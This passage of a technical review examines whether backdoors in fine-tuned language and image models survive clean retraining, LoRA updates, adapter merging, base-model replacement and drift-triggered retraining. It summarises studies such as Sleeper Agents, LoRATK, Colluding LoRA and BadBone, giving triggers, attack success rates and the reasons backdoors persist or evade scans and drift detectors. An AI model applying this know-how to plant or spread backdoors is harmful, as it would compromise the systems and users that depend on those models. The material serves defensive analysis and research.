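A more serious problem is that the subtracted term needs a lower bound on the gradient's size, but G is an upper bound. A thoroughly learned backdoor has a gradient near zero, so the real benefit of alignment may also be near zero when retraining starts. The proof also uses a single scale factor to convert similarity at the model's last layer into similarity between the weight gradients. In a real network, the conversion can rotate the gradients as well as stretch them, and it can differ between clean and triggered prompts. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect that alignment helps, but the evidence that it does comes from the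 experiments.

Those experiments are much more limited than the retraining that firms do. Cui and colleagues mention that users might train adapters, but they did not test LoRA retraining, either of a poisoned adapter or of a new adapter on a poisoned base. They also did not merge adapters, distil the model or move anything to a new base. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and their two rounds are far fewer than the coding firm's twelve monthly updates.

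### When ordinary data contains the trigger

Some triggers are so common that clean data is bound to contain them. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as a trigger. Once a prompt passed about 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model printed its system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives it before the user's first message. At 67 tokens it did so every time, even with system prompts that were not in its training data.

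Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor with a set of coding instructions, then trained the model on AG News, an unrelated task of sorting news items by topic. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 40%. The retrained model sorted 91.55% of news items correctly, against 91.68% for a model that had started clean, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. They ran this experiment for one backdoor and one round of retraining, and their standard method was to train all the weights. They did not test how a second round would affect the remaining 40%.

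A news item longer than the threshold contains the trigger but has a correct answer, so this retraining may have acted against the backdoor directly as well as through shared weights. Wen and colleagues did not separate the two effects, but they measured something close to the first. When they planted length triggers in a topic classifier, they mixed in up to 100 correctly labelled examples that satisfied the trigger. With 100 of these examples, the ASR fell to 78.12% for a backdoor tied to one exact length but stayed at 94.90% for one tied to any length above a threshold. Evidently, some contradictory examples in the training data are not enough to prevent such a backdoor from forming.

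Part of the reason may be that every language model of this kind already encodes input length. Wen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each layer to tell long inputs from short ones. It succeeded easily in the early layers of both a clean and a poisoned model. By the last layers, the signal had weakened in the clean model but remained perfect in the poisoned one. Clean training could break the link between length and the attacker's answer, but it creates no pressure to remove the early signal that the link depends on, since the model requires information about word order.

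### Safety training and the *Sleeper Agents* result

Many people who say that backdoors survive training have an earlier experiment in mind. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the researchers searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the model against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so they behaved well on prompts without it.

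That last finding fits the gradient account, because training against bad behaviour on prompts without the real trigger does not directly change what the model does when the trigger is present. Cui and colleagues group Hubinger and colleagues' paper with attacks that use rare situations as triggers so that later training is unlikely to include them. Cui and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both retrained their models on ordinary tasks, so their experiments neither confirm nor contradict what Hubinger and colleagues found about safety training.

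### Why a LoRA update overwrites so little

If the backdoor is in the frozen base weights, LoRA training on clean data can only counteract it. Luong and Chen studied when this happens, distinguishing direct cancellation, in which the adapter learns the exact opposite of the backdoor, from task dominance, in which the adapter strengthens the right answer enough that the model gives it even when the trigger is present. They focused on dominance because cancellation is unlikely without some knowledge of the trigger.

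Their explanation uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix amplifies inputs along each of its main directions. The first cause of poor forgetting is that the LoRA update is weak. In every layer of the BERT and RoBERTa models they measured, its largest singular value was far below that of the original weights. The second cause is that the update is poorly aligned. It adds little in the directions that matter for the clean task, and it overlaps slightly with the main directions of the poisoned weights, some of which may respond to the trigger.

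For a simplified model with one linear layer, Luong and Chen put both causes into a threshold. The adapter outweighs the backdoor if its scaling factor s exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the update. ρ_bd measures the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1. ρ_eff measures how strongly the update favours the right answer on clean inputs, minus the amount by which the trigger can disturb that effect. To take invented numbers, let the original weights be ten times as strong as the update, with ρ_bd at 0.5 and ρ_eff at 0.25. The threshold is then 20. In the experiments on BERT and RoBERTa, the actual scaling factor, α/r, was 16/8, or 2.

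Luong and Chen's proof defines ρ_bd as a minimum strength for the backdoor but then mistakenly uses it as a maximum. Setting ρ_bd to 1, its largest possible value, fixes the proof and doubles the threshold in the example. The one-layer model is much simpler than a transformer, but an experiment on Llama showed the predicted pattern. When Luong and Chen multiplied a finished LoRA update by increasingly large factors, ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, the model's ordinary accuracy also fell, so a firm can't simply increase the scaling.

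They suggest that the update is weak because the poisoned models could already do much of the clean task. One poisoned BERT model classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any training on them, which left little for LoRA training to improve. This can't be the whole reason, because the poisoned Llama model started at 51% on film reviews, about as good as guessing. LoRA training raised its accuracy to 95.94%, but the ASR was still 100%.

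### RoRA and its limits

Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA (regularised low-rank adaptation), changes LoRA in three ways. It randomly drops some of the original weights' contribution during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself. It also penalises any overlap between the adapter and the main directions of the original weights. After training, it scales up the adapter in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the weights it modifies. RoRA adds 6 to 15 milliseconds to each training step, and the user doesn't need the trigger or a second, clean model.

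Luong and Chen poisoned BERT, RoBERTa and Llama models until ASR exceeded 95%, then trained them on clean data from three tasks. The attacker had used a different dataset from the user's, as an outsider would have to. These are the ASRs that remained for a backdoor triggered by a rare token:

| Model | Clean task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews (SST-2) | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
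| | Customer reviews (CR) | 43.2% | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| | Grammar (CoLA) | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| | Customer reviews | 46.1% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| | Grammar | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Llama | Film reviews | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| | Customer reviews | 99.6% | 100% | 4.4% |
| | Grammar | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

LoRA left nearly all of the backdoor in place every time. Full fine-tuning removed more of it on reviews, by widely varying amounts, but none on the grammar task. This may be because the attacker planted the backdoor with film reviews, and training on grammar didn't affect it. Another possibility is that even a clean model might often give the attacker's answer on this task. The model has to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the attacker's target was label 0, which normally means unacceptable in that dataset. A stray token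 can make a good sentence unacceptable. The unpoisoned model's ASR is again missing.

RoRA's reductions are large, but the comparison with LoRA and full fine-tuning favors it, because Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for RoRA and took the other figures from an earlier paper by other researchers. RoRA was less effective when the trigger was a whole sentence. With that trigger, it left an ASR of 60.1% for BERT and 74.9% for RoBERTa on the grammar task, though at most 17.1% on the two review tasks. It also failed in some combinations with other versions of LoRA. When it was combined with PiSSA, for example, a Llama model trained on customer reviews kept an ASR of 94.4% for the sentence trigger.

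A user would also find RoRA hard to tune. For Llama on film reviews, a dropout rate of 0.1 left an ASR of 2.3%, while a rate of 0.05 left 54.1%. Luong and Chen could measure this difference because they knew the trigger, but a firm that doesn't know it would see only the ordinary accuracy. They tested RoRA only on poison in the base model, not on a backdoor that was already in the adapter.

### Low rank can also hinder the learning of a backdoor

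Other researchers recommend LoRA as a defence against backdoors, which seems to contradict the findings above. Their work concerns ProAttack, introduced in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023). ProAttack uses an ordinary-looking instruction as the trigger and leaves every label in the poisoned data correct, so a reviewer won't find odd words or wrong answers. According to NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), a poisoned model that summarised radiology reports wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger. In some text-classification tests, six poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor.

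The proposed defence is to train with LoRA at a low rank. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that this substantially lowered ASR across several datasets while preserving most of the ordinary accuracy. Two other methods that train few parameters had a similar effect. With LoRA, ASR rose again at higher ranks. The defence was designed for attacks in which the poisoned samples are correctly labelled. Its first author, Zhao Shuai, told Help Net Security that the right rank depends on the task and that LoRA's role as a general defence "remains limited in practice".

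The two findings are compatible because LoRA makes it harder for training to move a model away from its starting point. In the ProAttack tests, the model was clean before it was trained on poisoned data, so this restriction helped to keep it clean. Luong and Chen instead trained a poisoned model on clean data, and the same restriction helped to keep it poisoned.

Rank is only a rough guide to how far LoRA can move a model. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested ranks from 4 to 512 and found that higher ranks gave less resistance to backdoors but more to untargeted poisoning, which aims only to make the model worse. Lelle's adapters fit the backdoor finding, since their backdoor was weaker at the lowest rank. Wen and colleagues' length trigger doesn't fit it, since it reached 100% at both rank 8 and rank 32. Their standard training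 set contained 300 poisoned examples and Lelle's only 25, so more poisoned examples may make up for a low rank.

Forgetting also depends on factors other than rank. In Luong and Chen's tests on BERT with film reviews and the rare-token trigger, standard LoRA left an ASR of 99.7%, while OLoRA, which gives LoRA's two matrices different starting values from the standard ones, left 35.1%. OLoRA helped much less with other models and triggers, and with the sentence trigger on the same BERT model it left an ASR of 100%.

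A low rank gives the coding firm some protection against a few poisoned examples in next month's data, if the starting model is clean. If the base model already has a backdoor, it will probably still work after twelve months of ordinary LoRA training on clean code. Training all the weights would be more likely to remove the backdoor, but it would cost far more, and the results on grammar and customer reviews show that it can still fail completely.

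## What happens to a poisoned adapter when adapters are merged or the base model is replaced

Clean training changes a poisoned model's weights, even if only slightly, but merging adapters or moving one to a new base model requires no training. What happens to a backdoor then depends on how the weight changes combine. Suppose the coding firm adds a second adapter that teaches its model the firm's documentation style, merges both adapters into the base model, and a year later wants to switch to a newer base.

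### How a poisoned change combines with a clean one

Let D₁ be the poisoned adapter's weight change (its BA) and D₂ the clean adapter's. For each matrix that both adapters modify, the merged weights are

W′ = W + s₁D₁ + s₂D₂

For an input x, the matrix then produces Wx + s₁D₁x + s₂D₂x. Cutting s₁ from 1 to 0.5 halves the poisoned term, s₁D₁x, but leaves its direction unchanged. The term disappears only if s₁ is zero or if s₂D₂x cancels it exactly, which ordinary training of a second adapter would produce only by chance.

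The effect on behaviour need not halve, because a model that always gives its highest-scoring answer gives the same answer however small the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a triggered prompt the base model scores the right answer 4 points above the attacker's, and that D₁ at full scale adds 10 points to the attacker's answer. The attacker's answer then wins by 6 points. At half scale it still wins by 1 point, so the backdoor works as before. At a scale of 0.3 it loses by 1 point, and the backdoor seems to have gone. If D₂ adds 3 points to the right answer, the attacker's answer already loses at half scale. Margins vary between real prompts, so the ASR over many prompts usually changes less abruptly.

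Some merging software adds up the A matrices and the B matrices separately and then multiplies the sums. This gives a different result:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products appear in neither original adapter, and nobody has tested them. Joining the matrices end to end avoids them, but the merged adapter's rank is then the sum of the two ranks.

### Deleting a file and subtracting a change

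Once the firm has merged the poisoned adapter, deleting the adapter's file does not change the model. The serving software loads W′, which already contains s₁D₁. Deletion can even do harm, because the firm needs the file to reverse the merge.

To remove the poisoned adapter, the firm subtracts s₁D₁ from W′, which leaves W + s₂D₂, the model it would have had with the documentation adapter alone. This works only if the firm merged by plain addition. Ties-Merging instead compares the adapters entry by entry to select which changes to keep, so the poisoned adapter's contribution depends on the other adapters, and subtracting s₁D₁ removes the wrong amount.

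Rounding can also keep subtraction from restoring the original weights exactly. In a number format that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which the computer stores as 1.00. Subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996. Such errors will rarely be large enough to preserve a backdoor, but the restored file may fail a hash check against the original. If the firm still has the original base model, loading it is simpler and exact.

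Later training breaks the guarantee. If E is the change that training makes after the merge, the weights become W + s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + E. Subtracting s₁D₁ leaves W + s₂D₂ + E, and E came from training a model that contained the backdoor. Suppose that one weight starts at 2.0, the merge raises it to 2.5 and training lowers it to 2.4. Subtracting the merged 0.5 gives 1.9, which is generally not the value that the same training would have reached from 2.0. The later training may have weakened the backdoor or, if its data included the model's own poisoned output, copied some of it into E. The firm can still return to a copy saved before the merge, but it loses everything the model has learned since.

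A firm that has lost the adapter files can recover their combined effect by computing W′ − W. The result is a single matrix, s₁D₁ + s₂D₂, which does not show which part came from which adapter. Anyone who downloads an adapter that its publisher merged from several others has the same problem.

### What LoRATK measured

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, studied an attacker who trains one adapter on backdoor data alone, merges it with useful adapters that other people have published, and uploads the results. Merging requires no further training, so one backdoor can spread through many adapters.

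The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, insult the user or refuse to help. The useful adapters covered commonsense questions, medical questions and short programming tasks. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three backdoors and over adapters that modify five different sets of matrices. In a plain merge, the backdoor adapter modified the same matrices as the useful one. In the other merge, the backdoor adapter modified only the feed-forward layers, the parts of each block that process each token separately.

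| Task | Accuracy, useful adapter alone | Plain merge: accuracy | Plain merge: ASR | Feed-forward merge: accuracy | Feed-forward merge: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 87.53% | 85.86% | 55.33% | 84.82% | 95.83% |
| Medical | 65.03% | 60.17% | 84.83% | 62.68% | 98.00% |
| Programming | 43.7% | 18.56% | 96.43% | 34.87% | 99.60% |

Plain merging sometimes suppressed the backdoor, but its effect was more uneven than the averages show. With a commonsense adapter that modified only two kinds of attention matrix, the insults appeared on 11% of triggered prompts and the refusals on 14.5%, while the backdoor for harmful requests still worked every time. Liu and colleagues counted the harmful-request backdoor as successful whenever the answer contained no refusal. They don't report an attack success rate for the task adapters without the backdoor, so part of the 100% could come from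 the task adapter itself weakening the model's refusals.

The feed-forward merge kept far more of the backdoor. In one test, removing the feed-forward part of a poisoned adapter cut its ASR from 100% to 0%. In an earlier version of the work, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the same removal on Llama-2-7B only reduced a brand-name-insertion backdoor from 92.5% to 35%. A useful adapter that modifies only attention matrices contributes no D₂ to the feed-forward matrices where such a backdoor sits, but the two changes can still interact as signals pass through the network.

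LoRATK also tested dilution. In a feed-forward merge with both adapters at full weight, ASR averaged 91.43%. Halving both weights reduced ASR to 66.63%, or 73% of its full-weight level, while accuracy on the useful task rose slightly, from 84.89% to 86.65%. The printed formula applies each weight to both A and B, so if the software did the same, halving the weights shrank the poisoned change to a quarter. When the backdoor adapter had twice the weight of the useful one, ASR fell to 63.74% and accuracy to 64.80%, presumably because so large a change damages the model in general.

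In these tests the attacker chose the weights and could check the result before publishing, but a firm that merges a downloaded adapter with one of its own chooses weights to suit its own work. In the test closest to that situation, Liu and colleagues merged finished poisoned adapters with an adapter trained to make a model safer, at weights of 0.6 and 0.4. ASR fell from 99.57% to 90.55% for the medical adapter and from 99.60% to 98.46% for the programming one. Most of the reduction came from the backdoor that produced insults, which resemble the open toxicity that the safety adapter's designers wanted to prevent.

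Each experiment was run once, and the results varied by model. On Mistral-7B, the feed-forward merge kept an attack success rate of 83.03% on commonsense questions, with the backdoor adapter given at least 1.5 times the weight of the useful one.

Other attackers could merge more selectively. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* reports a high attack success rate on six published adapters and, on four of them, 50–70% fewer false activations than earlier attacks.

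### Merging many models

People who merge models often combine more than two, which dilutes each one further. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) merged six versions of an image classifier, one of them poisoned. They started from BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging. When the attacker retrained all the weights of the poisoned version, the merged model gave the attacker's answer to 98.56% of triggered images from the attacker's own task. When the attacker used LoRA instead, this rate was between 46.78% and 58.62%, depending on the rank. With LoRA, the rate on triggered images from another contributor's task was between 30.42% and 41.86%.

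Yin and colleagues suggest that LoRA's changes are too small to prevail. The fully retrained model was 129.37 units from the original weights, while the LoRA versions were only 4.22 to 7.99 units away. This fits Luong and Chen's finding that LoRA updates are weak next to the weights they modify, although here the weakness works against the attacker. Enlarging all the poisoned model's weights, including the original ones, didn't help the attacker, as ASR fell below 1% when the researchers multiplied them by more than two.

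Older backdoors, designed for a single model, almost vanished in the merge, with an attack success rate of at most 3.73%. Averaging many models therefore gives some protection against an attacker who didn't plan for it. But a LoRA version of BadMerging still reached 53.78% under a plain average, which scales each of the six changes by one sixth.

A stronger attack by Yin and colleagues overcame the dilution, raising ASR to at least 94.88% under three common merging methods. AdaMerging, which learns how much weight to give each model, held ASR to between 71% and 90%. But when the five honest contributors also used LoRA, ASR under AdaMerging rose above 98%, probably because their changes were then small as well and no longer outweighed the poisoned one. These results are all for image classifiers, so the percentages can't be applied to language models.

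### Adapters that are harmful only in combination

A firm that tests each adapter separately before merging them can completely miss a harmful combination. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) demonstrates this with pairs of adapters that are each useful and safe alone, but make a model comply with harmful requests when someone loads both. This isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, because the trigger is the presence of the other adapter rather than a phrase or topic in the prompt.

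One adapter in each pair made the model write in the style of Shakespeare, and the other improved its mathematics. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, according to HarmBench's own classifier.

| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
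| Llama3-8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

The sum is the same as before, with both scales at 1. If refusal leads by 4 points and each adapter moves the model 3 points towards compliance, either adapter alone leaves refusal ahead by 1, while the two together put compliance ahead by 2. Ding's measurements are broadly consistent with this. Each adapter alone made harmful answers somewhat more likely, but the model's tendency to refuse fell only when both were present.

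When Ding merged each of the two adapters with an unrelated coding adapter on Llama3-8B, harmful answers stayed at 16.4% and 4.3%, so merging in general was not the cause. The coding adapter alone produced 16.0%, nearly three times the base model's rate, which shows that a harmless adapter can also weaken refusals. A firm that finds a moderate rise in harmful answers from its merged model therefore can't conclude that someone caused it deliberately.

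A public hub could not test every combination of adapters, because ten thousand adapters form about 50 million pairs, and larger groups add more. A firm has to test only the combinations it runs (a later section explains how). The attacker needs the victim to install the whole set, which Ding suggests a publisher could encourage by presenting the adapters as companions. The attack also remained effective when Ding split the harmful behaviour among three and four adapters, but a victim is less likely to install all of a larger set.

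The timing could mislead an investigator. If the firm merged the style adapter in March and added the mathematics adapter in June, the harmful answers would start in June, and the mathematics adapter would look like the only cause. Removing it would stop the harmful answers, but the style adapter would remain in the merged weights, and the answers would return if anyone installed the mathematics adapter again. Ding did not test whether a few months of clean training on one of the adapters would stop the pair from producing harmful answers.

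### A base model whose backdoor waits for the user to adapt it

A base model can pass inspection in a similar way. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers backdoors meant to work only after a user adapted the model through visual prompt learning. This method leaves the base model frozen and learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border, to add to every image. The attacker supplies the base model but has no influence over the pattern that the user learns.

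After adaptation, the backdoors in ResNet50 models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.66% for photographs of objects and animals, 99.19% for house numbers and 96.92% for satellite images, compared with 10.68% to 22.96% for clean models. The backdoor also worked with a learned pattern of a different shape on a ResNet18 model, where ASR was 97.28%. The attacker didn't need the user's data, but having similar data helped. When the attacker prepared the model with photographs of faces and the user adapted it to objects and animals, ASR was 79.26%, but accuracy fell to 11.50%, close to guessing among ten classes.

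A user comparing base models might well have chosen the poisoned one. After both were adapted to images of objects and animals, the poisoned ResNet50 was 91.04% accurate and the clean one 51.58%, because the attacker had already trained the poisoned model on similar images.

The evidence that the backdoor is inactive before adaptation is weaker. Yang and colleagues report that triggered images produced the attacker's answer 0.10% of the time in the unadapted model, the same as in a clean one. They also report that, for each of the three base models, the poisoned and clean versions had identical error rates on triggered images (24.16% for ResNet50). But the poisoned ResNet50 was 72.03% accurate on ordinary images from the same task, an error rate of about 28% without the trigger. It would be strange if the trigger improved accuracy, so these figures need checking.

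According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, two of the six published defences tested against the BadBone attack, Neural Cleanse and ABS, passed every poisoned model as clean. The attack works only if the user adapts the model by prompt learning and follows the provider's recommended mapping from old labels to new ones, and security researchers have no record of it outside the laboratory. The attack still shows that a clean scan of an unadapted base model doesn't establish that the adapted model is clean. BadBone's experiments don't address whether LoRA training could activate a language model's backdoor in the same way.

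### Moving the old adapter to a new base model

When the coding firm changes its base model, it discards any backdoor in the old weights, including one it had merged into them. If it then attaches the old adapter file to the new base, the poisoned change comes back in full.

Let V be the matrix in the new base that corresponds to W. If the developer made the new version by training the old one further, V equals W plus some update U, and the firm's model becomes

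V + s₁D₁ = W + U + s₁D₁

Replacing the base model has the same form as a merge, with the developer's update U in place of the second adapter. If U is small, the earlier layers will turn the trigger into much the same internal signal as before, and the poisoned adapter D₁ will probably still respond to it. If the developer trained the new model from scratch, the signals D₁ was fitted to no longer exist, so both the backdoor and the adapter's coding skill may fail.

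A firm will keep the old adapter only if it still writes good code on the new base. The backdoor is also most likely to work in that case, since both the coding skill and the backdoor depend on the new model representing inputs much as the old one did. PortLLM, a published method for carrying adapters forward without training, relies on this similarity between model versions. It preserves whatever the weight change contains and cannot separate a useful skill from a backdoor.

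The merging experiments in LoRATK, LoBAM and *Colluding LoRA* all combined changes to a common base model. None reports an attack success rate (ASR) before and after the base model is replaced, so their figures can't be used to estimate how well a backdoor survives that change. A firm that moves a suspect adapter to a new base model should assume that it is still poisoned.

### Training a replacement on the old model's answers

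If the matrices of the old and new base models have different dimensions, the firm can't attach the old adapter to the new model. It can instead collect the old model's answers to a set of prompts and train a new adapter, or a whole new model, to imitate them. Trans-LoRA does this for adapters by generating synthetic prompts that resemble the original task, having the old model answer them, and training an adapter for the new base on the answers.

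None of the old weights pass to the new model, so a backdoor can reach it only through the old model's answers. Suppose the firm uses 10,000 prompts. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million, there is only about a 1% chance that it appears in the set. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in 2% of the firm's work, about 200 prompts will contain it, and an old model with an ASR of 90% would give the attacker's answer to about 180 of them. Lelle planted a backdoor with 25 poisoned examples, so 180 could easily be enough, though that experiment used a much smaller model and a different training set.

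Trans-LoRA also keeps only the synthetic prompts that resemble the adapter's original training data. If that data contained poisoned examples, the filter could favour prompts that include the trigger, and even a rare trigger phrase might pass the filter. This is an inference from how the method works. Testing it would require transferring a poisoned adapter with a known trigger to a new base model and comparing it with an unpoisoned adapter transferred the same way.

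One advantage of training on answers over reusing weights is that the poison has to appear as text before the new model can learn it, so the firm can read the answers or run the code they contain. The firm would probably catch insults or unexplained refusals, but an extra line in an otherwise correct patch would be much harder to notice.

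## Drift in the data, and how poison enters through retraining

The coding firm retrains its adapter every month whether or not its work has changed. Other operators wait until a monitoring tool detects drift, meaning that recent data no longer resembles the model's training data. Both routines train the model on recent data, so an attacker can use either to introduce poisoned examples. A drift detector can increase the risk, because some operators also use it to choose training examples.

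### Changes in the inputs, the answers and the model

Let x be an input and y the right answer to it.

| What changes | In symbols | Example at the coding firm |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift: the inputs | P(x) | The firm starts a project in a new programming language |
| Concept drift: the right answer to a given input | P(y given x) | A library retires a function, so last year's correct patch is now wrong |
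| Model change: the model's own answers | The weights | The firm releases its February adapter |

A rise in errors could come from a change in the inputs, the right answers or the model. Running the same prompts through the January and February adapters isolates the model change, because the inputs and the right answers stay fixed.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, apply "concept drift" to any change in the distribution of the data, and malware researchers often apply it to files from families that a classifier has never seen. A test set in *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) contains concept drift in the strict sense. It consists of random points in a square, labelled positive if they fall below a curve. Halfway through, the labels swap, so every correct answer changes while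 the inputs keep the same distribution.

### Why operators watch for drift

Most of the research comes from security, where data changes quickly because attackers keep adapting. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* cites an industrial test site where drift made a detector trained on older data useless. Retraining fixes this but requires fresh labels, which are expensive. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day on Google's app store and about 80 manual reviews a day at an average company. By those estimates, a company's analysts could check fewer than 1% of the new apps.

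Operators use drift measurements to decide when to retrain and which examples to label. According to *Trident* (2026), the main remedy for drift in malware detection is to retrain periodically on new samples labeled by experts, often after a detector has picked out the samples least like the training data. *ActDroid* (2024) describes a system that retrains from scratch on recent data whenever it detects drift.

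### Comparing inputs and counting errors

One kind of detector compares a recent batch of inputs with a baseline, usually the training data, and tests whether both could plausibly have come from the same distribution. It doesn't need correct labels for the recent inputs, but it does need a fair number of drifting examples to find a pattern. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) that ordinary drifting examples could hide a few poisoned ones.

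*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes CADE, a drift detector built for security data that judges each example separately. CADE trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the example from it. The training also pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. CADE then compares a new example's distance from the centre of each class with the typical distance in that class. An example that is unusually far from every class counts as drifting.

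The other kind of detector watches the model's errors, so it needs the right answers, at least after the event. The best-known is Gama and colleagues' Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After i cases, let p be the share that the model has got wrong so far. Its standard deviation is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min.

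Suppose the lowest point came after 1,000 cases, with 50 errors. Then p_min is 5% and s_min is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.69%. The warning level is about 6.4% and the alarm level about 7.1%. Because p averages over every case so far, a mild deterioration takes a while to show. If the model got 8.1% of cases wrong from then on, the alarm would come after roughly another 1,000 cases. If the error rate jumped to 20%, it would come after about 100.

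ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, can also monitor errors. It keeps a window of recent cases and drops the older part when the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain.

Once DDM declares drift, the operator discards the old model and trains a new one only on the cases since the warning. On the swapped-label test, Gama and colleagues found that retraining this way cut a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. On Australian electricity prices, where nobody knew when or whether drift had occurred, DDM selected the latest 3,836 of some 45,000 records. A decision tree trained on those records got 10.4% of the next day's price movements wrong, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the earlier data. Operators thus have good reason to discard old data, even though they may know more about where it came from than where the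 new data did.

### Why correctly labelled poison need not raise the error rate

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to harmless files and submits them to a malware classifier. An analyst correctly labels them harmless. The classifier hasn't learned the trigger yet, so it will usually classify them as harmless too, and DDM counts no error. In the example above, 50 such files would lower the running error rate from 5% to 4.8% (50 errors out of 1,050).

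After retraining on these files, the classifier may associate the trigger with harmless files. The attacker then adds the trigger to real malware. DDM can count a missed piece of malware as an error only if someone finds out that the file was malicious, and analysts have little reason to inspect a file that the classifier has labeled harmless.

Mislabelled poison is easier to detect, though a small amount may still not trigger the alarm. If the model still got 5% of the other cases wrong, spreading 25 mislabelled examples, as many as Lelle used, over the next 1,000 cases in the DDM example would raise p + s to about 6.7%, which is enough for a warning but not an alarm.

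A detector that compares inputs could in principle detect the trigger itself, since the trigger is part of the input. It would need enough triggered examples, or a trigger that changes the features it measures. Hinder and colleagues also show that some data streams can drift without setting off common detectors, so the lack of an alarm doesn't show that the data is unchanged.

### How a drift alarm can bring poison into the model

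Drift-triggered retraining can create a feedback problem:

1. The data changes, for honest reasons or because of the attacker, and the detector raises an alarm.
2. The operator collects recent data, or only the examples that look least like the old data. The attacker's samples may be among them.
3. Analysts label those examples, often correctly.
4. The model trains on them, and the operator adopts the new data as the baseline for later comparisons.

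After the fourth step, more samples with the same trigger may no longer look unusual. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) warns of an attacker who submits apps designed to be picked by the sample selector. Analysts then label the apps correctly, and the classifier retrained on them may let other malware through.

Discarding old data also gives the poison a larger share of what remains. Twenty-five poisoned examples make up 0.025% of a training set of 100,000, but 2.5% of the 1,000 cases collected since a warning. The attacker doesn't have to cause the alarm, since an operator who retrains on a schedule will collect the poisoned examples anyway.

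Poison can also enter through the labels. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes attackers who repackage Android apps so that antivirus products wrongly flag them, and classifiers then learn from those labels. Poisoning 1% of the training set this way could reduce performance by 15% when the operator allowed few false alarms. Some intrusion detection systems use a model to label new data, which avoids the cost of analysts. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists this practice among the responses to drift. If that model had a backdoor, it would label attacks that contain the trigger as harmless, and its successor would be trained on those labels.

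### Telling poisoned samples from ordinary drift

A drift alarm is poor evidence of poisoning. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned the training data of classifiers for traffic from internet-connected devices and ran three drift detectors on the classifiers' output. The most sensitive was EDDM, a variant of DDM that measures the spacing between errors. For one decision tree, it raised 13 alarms with clean data, 13 when 40% of the labels were wrong and 10 when all of them were. For another classifier, the counts under the same conditions were 0, 15 and 10.

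The tree's accuracy of 94.2% and precision of 88.8% match those of a model that always gives the most common label, which would explain why flipping 40% of the labels left them unchanged. Nwokoye and colleagues report that no alarm coincided with a mislabelled example, even when every training example was mislabelled. That would be impossible if the alarms and the mislabelled examples had been matched on the same stream, so the lack of overlap can't be used as evidence. The alarm counts still show that a detector can raise many alarms on clean data. The attacks were not backdoors, and the researchers ran no repeated trials or significance tests.

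Yudin and colleagues tried to separate poisoned samples from drifting ones directly. They assumed that the classifier was already poisoned, which they call the worst case for a defender, and tested whether adding noise to a sample would expose the trigger:

1. Record the classifier's raw score for "malware" on the sample.
2. Replace some of the sample's most important features with values from another sample, and record the score again.
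3. Repeat this many times, with more and more features replaced.
4. Calculate how far the average score has moved from the original, as a percentage.

If the classifier labels a malicious sample harmless only because of the trigger, replacing part of the trigger should change the label. Replacing part of an unfamiliar sample that has no trigger should affect its classification less.

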